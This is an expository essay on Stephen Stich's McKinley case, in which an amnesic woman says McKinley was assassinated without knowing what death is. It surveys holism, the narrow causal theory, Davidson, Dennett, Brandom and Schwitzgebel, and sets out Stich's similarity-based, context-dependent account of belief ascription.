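# Stich's McKinley Case: Whether Believing Something Requires Understanding It

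## The McKinley case and the question it raises

People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes that it is raining, or a man misses a meeting because he believes that it is on Thursday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case. Philosophers' use of the word covers considered opinions and religious convictions, but most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. Our ordinary evidence that someone believes something is that she sincerely says it.

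In the McKinley case, that evidence seems to fail. An old woman says, sincerely and correctly, that President William McKinley was assassinated, but she no longer knows what an assassination is, or what dying is. Does she believe what she says? The American philosopher Stephen Stich published the case in 1983 in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, which argues that beliefs, as people ordinarily think of them, have no place in a mature science of the mind. Philosophers still disagree about what the case shows. A similar question now arises about language models, computer programs that produce true sentences about death and assassination, though people dispute whether they understand them.

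### Mrs. T

Stich (1983) calls the woman Mrs. T in the book's fourth chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. She was a real person whom his family employed when he was a child. She had followed politics closely around the turn of the century, and McKinley's assassination in 1901 shocked her deeply. When Stich first knew her, she was in her sixties and would often tell the story of the assassination and explain its effect on the politics of the day.

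In her seventies her memory began to fade, though her reasoning seemed to those around her as sharp as ever. She first forgot recent things, such as who had won a Senate race she had been following, or where she had left her knitting. Later she could not remember the difference between the Senate and the House, or how long a president's term lasted. Later still she forgot what a president did and who George Washington was.

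The conversation that made her famous among philosophers took place some weeks before her death. The questioner asks what happened to McKinley, and she replies that he was assassinated. She doesn't know where he is now. When asked whether he is alive or dead, she has to ask who is meant, and on hearing the name again says that she just doesn't remember. She cannot explain what an assassination is. When the questioner asks whether an assassinated person dies, she answers, "I used to know all that, but I just don't remember now." She does not remember what dying is, so she cannot say whether she herself has died. The questioner then asks whether she does remember what happened to McKinley, and she says yes, he was assassinated.

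She still follows the questions, knows that she once knew the answers, and at the end replaces McKinley's name with "he", which someone merely repeating a fixed string of sounds would not do. But she has lost nearly everything that would give the sentence a point. She cannot infer from it that McKinley is dead or that he is unavailable for a visit. The exact wording is weak evidence, though, because Stich introduces the exchange as "something like" what took place.

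Stich also idealises the case. People whose brain tissue degenerates often lose other mental faculties along with their memories, but he asks the reader to suppose that Mrs. T suffered a more or less pure loss of memory. On this supposition, the illness really erased the missing beliefs from her head and left her other faculties intact. His argument therefore concerns a partly imaginary Mrs. T rather than the woman his family knew.

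Stich stipulates that his Mrs. T's reasoning is intact and that her lost memories are gone, not merely out of reach. Neither faulty reasoning nor trouble retrieving what she knows about death can therefore explain her odd answers. She can presumably still infer from "McKinley was assassinated" that somebody was assassinated. But she can't conclude that McKinley is dead, because that requires the further belief that assassinated people die, which the illness has erased. Stich needs to exclude the other explanations because his target is the narrow causal theory, the view that a mental state is the belief it is because of how it would interact with perception, behaviour and other possible mental states.

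The question is whether she believed, at the time of the conversation, that McKinley was assassinated. Stich reports that "just about everyone" he has asked answers with a very clear no. He agrees, because he thinks someone who has no idea what an assassination is and no grasp of the difference between life and death cannot believe such a thing. He does not report how many people he asked or who they were, and he warns that judgements about what imaginary people believe shift with how one frames the question. Claire Hewson later published experiments that challenge his wider account of the everyday concept of belief.

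### Propositions, concepts and sentences in the head

Arguing about the verdict takes a small vocabulary, and philosophers do not all use it in the same way.

A *proposition* is what a sentence says, which can be true or false and which a person can believe. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" mean the same thing, so they express the same proposition. People can also take different attitudes to one proposition. Ahmed hopes that it will rain tomorrow, his neighbour fears it, and the forecaster believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) raises the question of whether any one kind of thing can be what is true or false, what people believe and what sentences mean. The rough idea is enough for Mrs. T's case. A well-informed person believes something about McKinley's fate, and the dispute is over whether Mrs. T believes it too.

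*Concepts* are the components of thoughts. *Concepts* (Shea 2024) gives the example of thinking that birds fly, which uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying. The same concept can be part of many thoughts, including wishes as well as beliefs. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, the fifth chapter of his book, Stich gives the example of the concept of water, which is part of his belief that water is H2O, his belief that most of the stuff in Lake Michigan is water, and his desire for a glass of water. The belief that McKinley was assassinated would then include a concept of McKinley and a concept of assassination. To *grasp* a concept is to understand it well enough to think with it. People who disagree about Mrs. T disagree about how much understanding is enough. A child who calls every four-legged animal a dog has presumably made some progress towards grasping the concept of a dog, but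 it is hard to say how much.

The *content* of a belief is what the believer takes to be true, which differs from what the belief is about. To use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, someone who believes that the earth moves has a belief about the earth, and its content is that the earth moves. Someone who believes that the earth stands still also has a belief about the earth, but with a different content. So even if Mrs. T's state of mind is in some way about McKinley, that doesn't settle what its content is.

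Stich distrusts the noun "content". Philosophers used to ask him what the content of Mrs. T's belief was, and he replied that the question makes no sense unless the word is defined. People describe beliefs with sentences, and he calls this "ascribing content", but he denies that everyday psychology recognises a further object, *the content*, which a belief has or lacks. One can accept this and still use the word, provided it means only what one specifies by finishing the phrase "the belief that...".

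A statement that completes that phrase for a particular person is a *belief ascription*. It has the form "S believes that p", where S is the person and p is a sentence, as in "Maggie believes that there are no pandas in Tibet." Whether an ascription is true does not depend on whether p is true. Los Angeles is east of Reno, but as Stich points out in his third chapter, *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, nothing follows about whether any given person believes it. Similarly, the fact that McKinley was assassinated does not show that Mrs. T believes he was. The choice of words can matter too. If Bart is a spy and is also the president of Yale, David may believe that Bart is a spy without believing that the president of Yale is one, because he may not know that they are the same man.

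The last idea is the *mental sentence*. Some philosophers think that to believe something is to have a sentence, or something very like one, stored in the brain. Stich asks the reader to imagine a tiny screen inside the head, covered with thousands of sentences. Merely being on the screen would not make a sentence a belief. If the screen showed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, it would hardly be a record of what its owner believed. The sentences must also affect the person's thought or behaviour, so they would not be beliefs if a surgeon could remove the screen without changing either. For instance, when "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian" are both on the screen, they should lead the brain to add "Sven loves pasta".

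The defenders of mental sentences suppose that the brain stores them in a neural code, much as a cassette tape of an audiobook stores sentences that no one can read by looking at the tape. The code need not correspond to English, since Koreans, babies and perhaps dogs also have beliefs. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the theory, proposed an innate code common to the whole species, the "language of thought". On this theory, Mrs. T's illness erased her stored sentences bit by bit, until hardly any were left except the one about McKinley.

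### Three questions in one

Stich asked people only whether Mrs. T believed that McKinley was assassinated. A "no" could mean several things, because the case combines three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether she has any belief here at all. Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations will look for something in her head that still plays the part of a belief, and Stich stipulates that a sentence is still there. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being inclined to act, speak and react in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists inclinations such as agreeing when someone else states the proposition, showing surprise if it turns out false, and relying on it in making plans. Mrs. T shows the first inclination but would probably lack the others. For example, she would have no reason to be startled if someone told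 her that McKinley was coming to dinner.

A person can have a belief other than the one the words seem to indicate. Stich imagines a German speaker, Otto, on whose inner screen the English words "It's raining" appear whenever snow begins to fall around him. The screen also shows the sentence "Rain is white", and Otto expresses the first of these beliefs by saying "Es schneit", the German for "It's snowing". Otto believes that it is snowing, despite the words on his screen. Mrs. T might likewise believe something when she answers, but it might be wrong to describe it as the belief that McKinley was assassinated.

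Whether Mrs. T understands the sentence she utters is a separate question from whether she believes what it expresses. People can understand a lie without believing it. Someone can also believe a proposition without understanding a particular sentence that expresses it. For example, a historian in Seoul who knows no English can believe that McKinley was assassinated but not understand the English sentence. If Mrs. T had only forgotten the word "assassination", as people forget names, she would be in something like the historian's position, and few would hesitate to credit her with the belief. But Stich's Mrs. T has forgotten what death is, so her failure to understand the sentence looks like evidence about her beliefs as well as her English.

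Stich infers Mrs. T's lack of the belief directly from her lack of understanding, so he uses his answer to the third question to answer the second. He is less definite about the first. *A Content Theory of Belief* separates the claim that a person has a belief from the specification of which belief it is. Stich still writes there of Mrs. T's isolated "belief", but doubts that it counts as the belief that McKinley was assassinated. In the earlier chapter, however, he imagines a man with a single sentence of some future science lodged in his head, and writes that it "hardly counts as a belief at all".

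The main views of the case differ on these questions. Stich thinks that when we ascribe a belief to someone, we compare their state of mind with one we might have ourselves, so whether Mrs. T counts as believing that McKinley was assassinated is a matter of degree and depends on the context. Fodor is an atomist, who thinks that the content of a belief doesn't depend on having any particular other beliefs. Ned Block notes in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* that Fodor even allows for minds with only one belief. A third view is that people can believe things using words they only partly understand, because they defer to other speakers about what those words mean. A fourth is that Mrs. T accepts that the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" is true without believing the proposition it expresses. Molecularists hold that a belief depends on a few essential connections rather than the whole network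 around it, so for them the case depends on whether the link between assassination and death is one of those few.

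## Stich's argument that a belief needs other beliefs around it

### The narrow causal theory

If beliefs are mental sentences, then the historian in Seoul and a schoolgirl in Ohio, who both believe that McKinley was assassinated, must have the same mental sentence, though they share no language and their brains presumably differ in many ways. On the narrow causal theory, two mental sentences are the same if they have the same pattern of causes and effects, and only that pattern matters. Seeing or hearing something can add a sentence to a person's store of beliefs. The sentence can then combine with others to produce new ones, and together with the person's desires it can make her act. Aydede (1993) explains in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, a critique of Stich's book, that Stich calls the theory narrow because it leaves out the person's social setting, natural environment and personal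 history.

Stich illustrates the theory with Otto again, whose inner screen now has the sentence "All men are mortal" on it. Stich's own screen has this sentence too, along with "Socrates was a man", and the two together once led him to infer that Socrates was mortal. Otto has never inferred this, because he has never heard of Socrates, or perhaps because he thinks Socrates was a dachshund. If only actual interactions counted, the two men would have different beliefs about human mortality merely because one of them knows about Socrates. Defenders of the theory avoid this by counting possible interactions as well. If Otto believed that Socrates was a man, he would conclude that Socrates was mortal, so he and Stich believe the same thing about men.

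A sentence's *causal potential* is all the interactions it has or could have with perception, behaviour and other mental states. It doesn't change when neighbouring sentences disappear, just as a key remains the same key when it is far from its door. This is why Mrs. T's case is a problem for the theory.

### The argument step by step

1. According to the narrow causal theory, anyone who has a stored mental sentence with the right causal potential believes that McKinley was assassinated.
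2. When Mrs. T was well, she had such a sentence.
3. Her illness erased most of her other mental sentences, but it did not touch this one or her ability to reason.
4. The sentence's causal potential is therefore unchanged. If someone restored everything that she has forgotten, the sentence would again lead her to conclude that McKinley is dead.
5. So the theory implies that she still believes that McKinley was assassinated.
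6. Nearly everyone Stich has asked denies that she believes it.
7. So the theory misdescribes the ordinary concept of belief.

Anyone who wants to keep the theory must either distrust the popular verdict or deny that the illness left the sentence's causal potential unchanged. Stich does not think the argument is decisive. He remarks in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* that counterexamples alone hardly ever defeat a theory, because its defenders can nearly always revise it, and he thinks only a better theory can defeat it.

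The numbered argument is purely negative. To reach the claim that a belief needs other beliefs around it, Stich has to explain why people change their answer about Mrs. T. Before her illness everyone would have said that she believed McKinley was assassinated, and near the end almost nobody would. As he describes the case, only her other beliefs have changed in between. He concludes that people take into account the network of beliefs around a belief when they decide how to describe it, and he calls this the holism of belief ascription.

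The conclusion also concerns only the ordinary concept of belief. According to Aydede, Stich recommends that psychologists stop talking about beliefs and sort mental states by causal potential instead. Stich imagines telling Mrs. T that if McKinley was assassinated, then he is buried in Ohio. She replies, "Well, then, he is buried in Ohio." Her reasoning is normal, and psychologists ought to be able to explain it in the same way as anyone else's. The obvious explanation is that she put two beliefs together, but psychologists can't use it if they may not say that she believes McKinley was assassinated.

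### Paul and E = mc²

Because Mrs. T is ill, people might be responding to her confusion rather than to her lack of beliefs about death, so Stich's other case involves no illness. He imagines that our descendants develop a successful scientific theory with its own technical terms, and that one of its sentences somehow gets onto the inner screen of Paul, a man living today. The sentence is "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." Paul may even say it aloud from time to time. It mostly has no effect on his thinking, because he has none of the rest of the theory for it to interact with, but it has the same causal potential as in the heads of the future scientists. The narrow causal theory therefore implies that Paul shares their belief, but Stich thinks common sense surely disagrees.

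Paul has lost nothing, so his case supports the diagnosis that the missing network matters. But the case is strange to judge because nobody alive knows what the sentence means. A reader might refuse to credit anyone with believing what looks like gibberish, whatever the right theory of belief is.

Stich's more familiar example is his eight-year-old son, who says that E = mc², as would most literate Americans over the age of seven. By the standards of the narrow causal theory, they plausibly have the same belief as a physicist. Stich is strongly inclined to think that his son's belief is radically different from the one the boy will express with the same formula if he stays interested in science for another decade or two. Stich argues that the boy needs a rich set of surrounding beliefs to have the physicist's belief, and that acquiring them need not significantly change the causal potential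 of his current belief.

That is doubtful in the case of physics. Block points out that nobody learns the Newtonian terms "force", "mass" and "kinetic energy" from definitions in words they already understand. Students learn them together, along with procedures for solving problems. This supports Stich's view that the boy can't have the physicist's belief by itself. But someone who learns to solve problems gains skills as well as beliefs, and those skills could change what he would infer from E = mc² even if nobody added another sentence to his store.

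People's judgements are also less settled when the person has many beliefs but they differ from ours. The future scientists would presumably agree with us that the Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen, though much of what they believe about hydrogen would be new to us. Stich finds that most people who haven't studied philosophy want to say yes and no when asked whether the scientists have the same belief about the airship as we do. He counts this against the narrow causal theory as well, since the theory gives a plain yes if the causal potentials match.

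### How much of the network matters

Stich writes that the content we ascribe to a belief depends, "more or less holistically", on the person's entire network of related beliefs. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, sets out an extreme version of this view, on which the content of each of a person's thoughts depends in part on the content of every other thought of the same kind. This has the absurd consequences that nobody can learn anything new and keep any of their old beliefs, and that two people can share one belief only if they share all of them. Ludwig argues that the extreme view is self-contradictory, and doubts that anyone has ever seriously held it.

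Mrs. T's case does not support the extreme view. One of the first things she forgot was who had won a recent Senate race, and surely nobody would have said then that she no longer believed McKinley was assassinated. Aydede complains that Stich never specifies how much of the network matters. The lost beliefs in Stich's examples all have close conceptual ties to the belief in question, as beliefs about death do to a belief about an assassination. So the examples show at most that a belief depends on some others, which is compatible with molecularism, the view that only a few connections are essential.

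### Davidson, Dennett, Sellars and Brandom

Other philosophers had already reached similar conclusions by different routes. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), the American philosopher Donald Davidson says that someone who thinks a gun is loaded must also believe that a gun is a weapon and a more or less lasting physical object. Davidson declines to give a fixed list of the beliefs required, but he thinks a great many are needed, because only their pattern settles what any one of them is about. He wonders whether ancient people who thought the earth was flat, and who knew nothing of the sun and planets as we conceive of them, were thinking about our earth.

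According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson arrives at this view by considering belief from the standpoint of a "radical interpreter", who has to work out a stranger's language and beliefs from scratch. He holds that such an interpreter can get the beliefs right only by attending to whether they are coherent and rational. This interpreter could not work out what Mrs. T believes from her last conversation alone, because translating "assassinated" as "promoted" would make her answers no less coherent.

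Daniel Dennett asks instead whether a scientist could give someone a single belief by surgery. In Dennett (1975), *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, a scientist who can read and write the brain's code tries to make a man called Tom believe that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When a friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, he says that he has an older brother in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name. If the surgery has left Tom's rationality intact, he is astonished at what he has just said and takes it back. If it has damaged his rationality, he may insist both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett argues that Tom doesn't have the new belief in either case, and that the scientist could give it to him only by also giving him many others that fit with it, perhaps indefinitely many.

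Tom knows what a brother is, but the new sentence conflicts with almost everything else he believes about his family. Mrs. T, by contrast, has hardly any beliefs left that her sentence could conflict with. So Tom's case supports the view that a sentence has to fit with a person's other beliefs to count as a belief, but it doesn't show that he needs those other beliefs to understand the sentence.

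Another example in the same essay is closer to Mrs. T's situation. In Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, a character reads in a journal that Balzac was married in Berditchev and repeats it aloud. Dennett remembers the sentence, and if someone offered him a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, he would answer "Berditchev". But he denies that he believes it, even though he understands the sentence, thinks it is probably true, and can recall it on demand. If that isn't enough for belief, Mrs. T's ready answer to the question about McKinley is weak evidence that she believes it. Many people would say, however, that Dennett does believe the sentence about Balzac, though not very confidently.

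Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom are interested in inference more than in stored beliefs. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars argues that someone can have even the concept of green only if she has many other concepts. She must know, for example, in what conditions one can tell a thing's colour by looking at it. Brandom develops the idea in *Articulating Reasons* (2000) with the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any human observer, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as a reason for thinking that the thing is coloured, or as ruling out that the thing is green, and it wouldn't move from "That's scarlet" to "That's red". Brandom therefore considers the squawk a mere response to red things, whereas a human who says the same words makes a judgement, because she can use them as a premise and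 give reasons for them.

Unlike the parrot, Mrs. T can use her sentence as a premise, as she does in the exchange about Ohio. But she has lost the inferences that depend on what an assassination is, and Brandom thinks a speaker must master those to have the concept of assassination. However, mastering an inference is an ability, and a person can have it without storing any sentence that describes it. If the knowledge Mrs. T lost was an ability of this kind, Stich's argument has a problem.

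### Was the lost knowledge a belief or a rule?

A healthy person can get from "McKinley was assassinated" to "McKinley is dead" in more than one way. She may also have the sentence "Assassinated people die" on her inner screen, and combine the two using the same logic she applies to every subject. Or she may have a *rule of inference*, by which the reasoning part of her mind adds "X is dead" whenever "X was assassinated" appears. She then needs no sentence about assassinated people on the screen.

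Stich's argument works if the link was a stored sentence. Erasing "Assassinated people die" leaves the sentence about McKinley unchanged, and it would lead to the old conclusion again if the missing sentence were restored. If the link was a rule, however, then Mrs. T's inability to say whether McKinley is alive or dead shows that the illness damaged her reasoning as well as her memory. Restoring the erased sentences would not repair the rule, because the rule was not one of them. Her sentence about McKinley would no longer have the effects it used to have, so its causal potential would have changed, contrary to step 4. A defender of the narrow causal theory could then agree with everyone else that she has lost the belief.

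Aydede presses a version of this objection, though his target is Stich's proposal for a psychology without beliefs. He argues that general rules of logic can't distinguish one mental sentence from another. For example, "McKinley was assassinated" and "McKinley was elected" both lead to the conclusion that something happened to somebody. Each also combines in the same way with the matching conditional, "If McKinley was assassinated (or elected), then he is buried in Ohio". If logic alone fixed a sentence's causal potential, the two would have the same potential. Perception might help, but Aydede thinks it could do so at most for a small class of sentences about what people observe. The psychologist therefore needs more specific generalisations, such as that people who come to believe someone has been assassinated typically come to believe that person is dead. This generalisation is no longer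 true of Mrs. T, whether she lost a stored belief or a rule. So it is as hard to specify her state in Stich's new psychology as it was to specify her beliefs in the old one.

The imagined exchange about Ohio doesn't help Stich here. Suppose someone accepts "McKinley was gorped" without knowing what gorping is. When told that if McKinley was gorped then he is buried in Ohio, this person will also conclude that he is buried in Ohio. Mrs. T's reply shows that she can still draw logical inferences from the sentence, but the sentence may have lost the connections that made it about an assassination.

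### What Stich can reply

Stich can first appeal to how he set up the case. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* he describes an "inference device" that scans the screen and adds new sentences to it, and in *A Content Theory of Belief* his diagram of the mind separates the store of beliefs from the inference mechanism. He stipulates that Mrs. T's illness affects only the store. So "Assassinated people die" must have been one of her stored sentences, or she could still tell the questioner that McKinley is dead.

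An argument from Dennett partly supports Stich's stipulation. Drawing on a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, Dennett argues that not everything we know can be a stored sentence. If the reasoning device had to look up a sentence that told it how to use its other sentences, it would need a further sentence about how to use that one, and so on without end. But this regress arises over logic, such as the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". It doesn't show that a link as specific as the one between assassination and death has to be a rule. It seems quite possible for someone to look up "assassinate" in a dictionary and simply remember what she read.

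The stipulation alone would be a rather thin defence, since a critic could reply that real people aren't like that. Stich has a better answer, which involves two women who have the same last conversation with the same questioner. One has lost a rule and the other has lost a stored sentence. According to the narrow causal theory, the woman who lost the rule has stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated, but the woman who lost the sentence still believes it. It is hard to imagine anyone who heard both conversations agreeing with that, even after a neurologist had explained the difference. The people Stich asked were confident that Mrs. T lacked the belief, without needing to know how her brain had stored the fact that assassinated people die. So the theory is wrong about the woman who lost the sentence, even if it is right about the other.

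Stich's book contains a series of cases that fits this reply well. Nine men, all called Dave, keep every sentence on their screens but lose more and more of the rules they reason with. The first Dave can no longer chain conditionals together. He believes that if his wife works late she does not feed the dog, and that if she does not feed the dog he must, but he does not infer that he must feed the dog if she works late. The eighth Dave says that if it's raining he should take his umbrella, sees that it is raining, and draws no conclusion about the umbrella. Stich is strongly inclined to deny that this Dave still believes what he says about umbrellas. He concedes that the narrow causal theory can partly accommodate these men, because the causal potential of their sentences has changed. But the theory explains only why people become reluctant to ascribe the belief to the Daves, and not why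 they become reluctant to ascribe it to his Mrs. T, who has lost sentences but kept her rules.

A defender could still amend the theory by counting the specific sentences a person actually has, as well as the interactions that are possible. Under the amended theory, neither woman would have the belief. But the defender would then concede most of what Stich wanted, since whether Mrs. T believed that McKinley was assassinated would depend on what else she believed. If the defender relies on rules instead, someone has to say which rules a person can lose without losing the belief. For example, a woman who no longer infers that an assassinated president needs a successor presumably still believes that McKinley was assassinated.

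Animals make any such requirement look too strict. Stich borrows Bertrand Russell's story of a Christmas turkey that runs towards its executioner because it believes it is about to be fed. Nobody finds this description odd, though the turkey probably reasons less like a normal human than any of the Daves does, and it can hardly have many beliefs about food. If people demanded the same inferences and surrounding beliefs whenever they ascribed a belief, they should hesitate more over the turkey than over the eighth Dave, but they hesitate less.

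## The view that believing is a matter of degree and context

In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich proposes that people attribute beliefs by comparing the believer's state of mind with one they might be in themselves, and that how close the match has to be depends on why the question came up. This could be how people judge the turkey and the Daves, if they don't check them against one list of required beliefs and inferences.

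### What a speaker does in ascribing a belief

Suppose someone says, "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury." On Stich's account, the speaker says that Andrea has a belief and indicates which one by play-acting, uttering "lead floats on mercury" as if she were asserting it herself. She is claiming that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker to say those words. Stich borrows from Davidson the idea that the word "that" points to the utterance following it, much as someone might say "the boy went like that" and pull a face.

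The word "normally" matters because people also lie. Stich can't just speak of sincere utterances, since a sincere utterance is presumably one that comes from the speaker's belief, which would make his account circular. He appeals instead to how assertions typically come about. Because most assertions are straightforward, he supposes that they are produced in much the same way, with one state playing the central part. Someone who ascribes a belief also doesn't need to have asserted its content in earnest. Probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, but we can still say that a confused tourist believes it, because we can imagine the state we would be in if we did assert it.

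Stich once thought that the two states had to be identical in content, and looked for a definition of that identity. He gave up the search partly because of psychologists' work on how people sort things into categories. People judge robins to be more typical birds than chickens, and they agree more quickly that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is. This suggests that they compare a thing with typical examples rather than applying a definition. He came to think that people judge beliefs by similarity too.

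### Three kinds of similarity

Two beliefs have *causal-pattern similarity* if they would interact in similar ways with perception, behaviour and other mental states. The narrow causal theory makes this the only test of whether people share a belief. Stich considers it the basic test, because people apply the others only to states that have roughly the right causal pattern. But two beliefs can match in only part of the pattern. A colour-blind man's belief that something is red may combine with his other beliefs in the usual way, even though unusual experiences produce it. It sounds natural to deny that he really believes a ball is red when Stich's story is about how he sees it, but to say that he believes a lever is red when the story is about his reasoning.

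*Ideological similarity* is the extent to which two beliefs belong to similar networks of other beliefs, which need not be political. People can assess it one concept at a time. For example, Boris and Marie both say that abstract art is bourgeois, and they have similar beliefs about what is bourgeois but very different ones about abstract art. They may count as sharing a belief in a conversation about class but not in one about painting.

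*Reference similarity* depends on whether the words people would use to express their beliefs refer to the same things. A modern American who says "Ike was a politician" means Dwight Eisenhower. A Victorian who says the same sentence about a certain Reginald Angell-James has a different belief, however alike the two speakers are otherwise. Stich doesn't settle what makes a word refer to something, but he mentions the history linking a speaker's word to the thing and how the speaker's community uses the word. Mrs. T does well by both standards. Her use of "McKinley" goes back to the president whose death shocked her, and the people around her still use "assassinated" for assassinations.

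Which similarity matters most depends on the conversation. Stich asks whether the USSR is more similar to Canada or to Cuba. The answer is Canada if people have been discussing climate and terrain, and Cuba if they have been discussing political systems, even though the three countries are the same in both conversations.

The theory also explains why nobody can say when Mrs. T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. Each thing she forgot made her network of beliefs only a little less like other people's. Stich thinks her state became "less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated", with no point at which it stopped being that belief. Conversely, as Stich's son learns more physics, it becomes more appropriate to say that he believes E = mc², but there is no particular lesson at which he starts to believe it.

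### The buttons and the quiz show

If Stich is right, a change of context alone should be able to change the verdict on Mrs. T, so he imagines an experiment at about the time of her last conversation. Someone leads her into a room where she sees a person she cares for, say Mr. T, sitting in a booth and wired to a chair. They tell her that he is receiving painful electric shocks, and he plays along by screaming convincingly. She has two buttons in front of her. The red one will end the shocks if McKinley was assassinated, and the green one will end them if he wasn't. Mrs. T hurries to press the red button.

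Stich finds it "all but impossible" to resist saying that she chooses red because she believes McKinley was assassinated. Her memory is as bad as it was in the interview, but the interviewer wanted to know what she understood by her answer, while people watching the experiment want to explain what she did. The fact that she can still reason from the sentence matters much more to that explanation than the fact that she has forgotten what death is.

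The quiz-show case does the same for E = mc². Two producers want a child called Alice to win a small sum but not the grand prize. One suggests asking her, for the grand prize, what E equals in Einstein's famous equation. The other, who has interviewed Alice at length, objects that she knows that E = mc². It is natural to say this, although Alice knows hardly any physics. In a story where she had to use the equation to solve a problem, people would be inclined to deny that she even believes it.

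Stich gives no formula for combining the three similarities. He has in mind something like the psychologist Amos Tversky's feature-matching measure, with weights that shift with context, and he leaves the details to people who build computer simulations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we score Mrs. T's state from 0 to 1 on each of the three kinds of similarity to a healthy speaker's belief, multiply each score by its weight, and add the results.

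| Kind of similarity | Mrs. T's score | Weight in the interview | Weight at the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal pattern | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ideological | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reference | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **0.25** | **0.81** |

If a total above 0.5 counts as believing, she does not believe in the interview but easily does at the buttons, even though her scores are the same in both. Before her illness, with an ideological score of 0.9, she would have reached 0.89 in either setting. But any such cut-off is artificial. With the interview weights, her total would fall below 0.5 when her ideological score fell to about 0.41, so she would have stopped believing on the day she forgot some particular fact. Stich denies that the everyday concept contains any such line. Simply adding the weighted scores also does not reflect his point that the causal pattern is basic. A sentence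 in the head that affected nothing could still score highly in the interview if its network and reference matched, but nobody would call it a belief.

On this theory, both verdicts about Mrs. T are correct. Stich says the same ascription of a belief to an animal at a given time can be true in one conversation and false in another. Likewise, an interviewer who says Mrs. T doesn't believe McKinley was assassinated isn't contradicting an experimenter who says she does. Similarly, if one person calls a boy tall for his age and another says he isn't tall enough for the basketball team, they needn't disagree.

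The button case seems to lend some support to the narrow causal theory, which implies that Mrs. T has the belief. Stich allows that a defender of that theory could require similar causal patterns instead of identical ones, and could then explain some effects of context. But the defender still couldn't explain the judgment that she lacks the belief in the interview case.

The experiment may be weak evidence, because it is imaginary and the verdict on it is Stich's own. The instructions also contain the same words that Mrs. T remembers, so her choice might show only that she takes the sentence to be true, whatever it means. The quiz-show case has the same weakness, because a contestant needs only the right words to win.

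### Two objections

Stich considers the objection that similarity comes in degrees but believing does not, since a person either believes that McKinley was assassinated or doesn't. He attributes this impression to grammar. People readily think of tallness and baldness as matters of degree because English has the comparatives "taller" and "balder". It has no comparative for "couch" or "eggbeater", yet one could easily build a row of objects that starts with a perfect couch and ends with something that is hardly a couch. He thinks the stages of Mrs. T's illness form such a row.

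The reply shows that people can't find the point at which Mrs. T stopped believing, but it doesn't quite show that there is no such point. Some philosophers think that even a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. But anyone who says this about Mrs. T must explain what could determine the boundary, and nothing she forgot looks like a good candidate.

A second objection is that similarity is too vague. If to ascribe a belief is only to say that two states are similar, ascriptions should always be rather loose, but some are so exact that changing one word makes them false. Stich answers with two scenes in the National Gallery. Strolling around, he remarks that Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent is very similar to Rembrandt's portrait of a Polish nobleman. The remark is loose, and it would still be true if the nobleman had been painted without his earrings. In the gallery's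 laboratory, an expert examining the Rembrandt and a forgery under a microscope says that they are very similar. She would not have said so if the forger had left out the earrings.

Both speakers use the same word, and the setting makes one of the remarks precise. Stich thinks that belief ascriptions are exact when the believer speaks our language, shares most of our beliefs, and is in a situation where the exact words matter. They are looser when the believer is a small child or someone from an unfamiliar culture. This seems a good answer to the charge that all ascriptions must be vague, but Stich still has to explain how a conversation sets the standard, and he offers examples rather than rules.

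### Schwitzgebel's in-between beliefs

Believing can be a matter of degree even if people do not compare the believer with themselves. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) develops a version of dispositionalism in which the believer is compared with a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with a given belief. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to say so, to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, to feel surprised if she finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough in the right respects, which depend on the context.

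One of Schwitzgebel's examples resembles Stich's quiz show. A child studying for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, and remembers it, but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If the topic is how she will do in a quiz on dates, one might well say that she believes the Pilgrims landed there in 1620. In other conversations one would not say so, because she won't conclude that Europeans landed there. Schwitzgebel stresses that the child's state of mind is the same throughout and only the best way to describe it changes.

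He calls such cases *in-between* believing. His earlier paper *In-Between Believing* (2001) defines this as a state in which it is not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that she fails to believe it. This is different from being unsure. For example, Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, cheerfully agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly uses words like "anarquista" as masculine when talking about a man. She would confidently assert the rule in some situations and confidently reject it in others, when she has an exception in mind, so she isn't simply 60 per cent confident of it.

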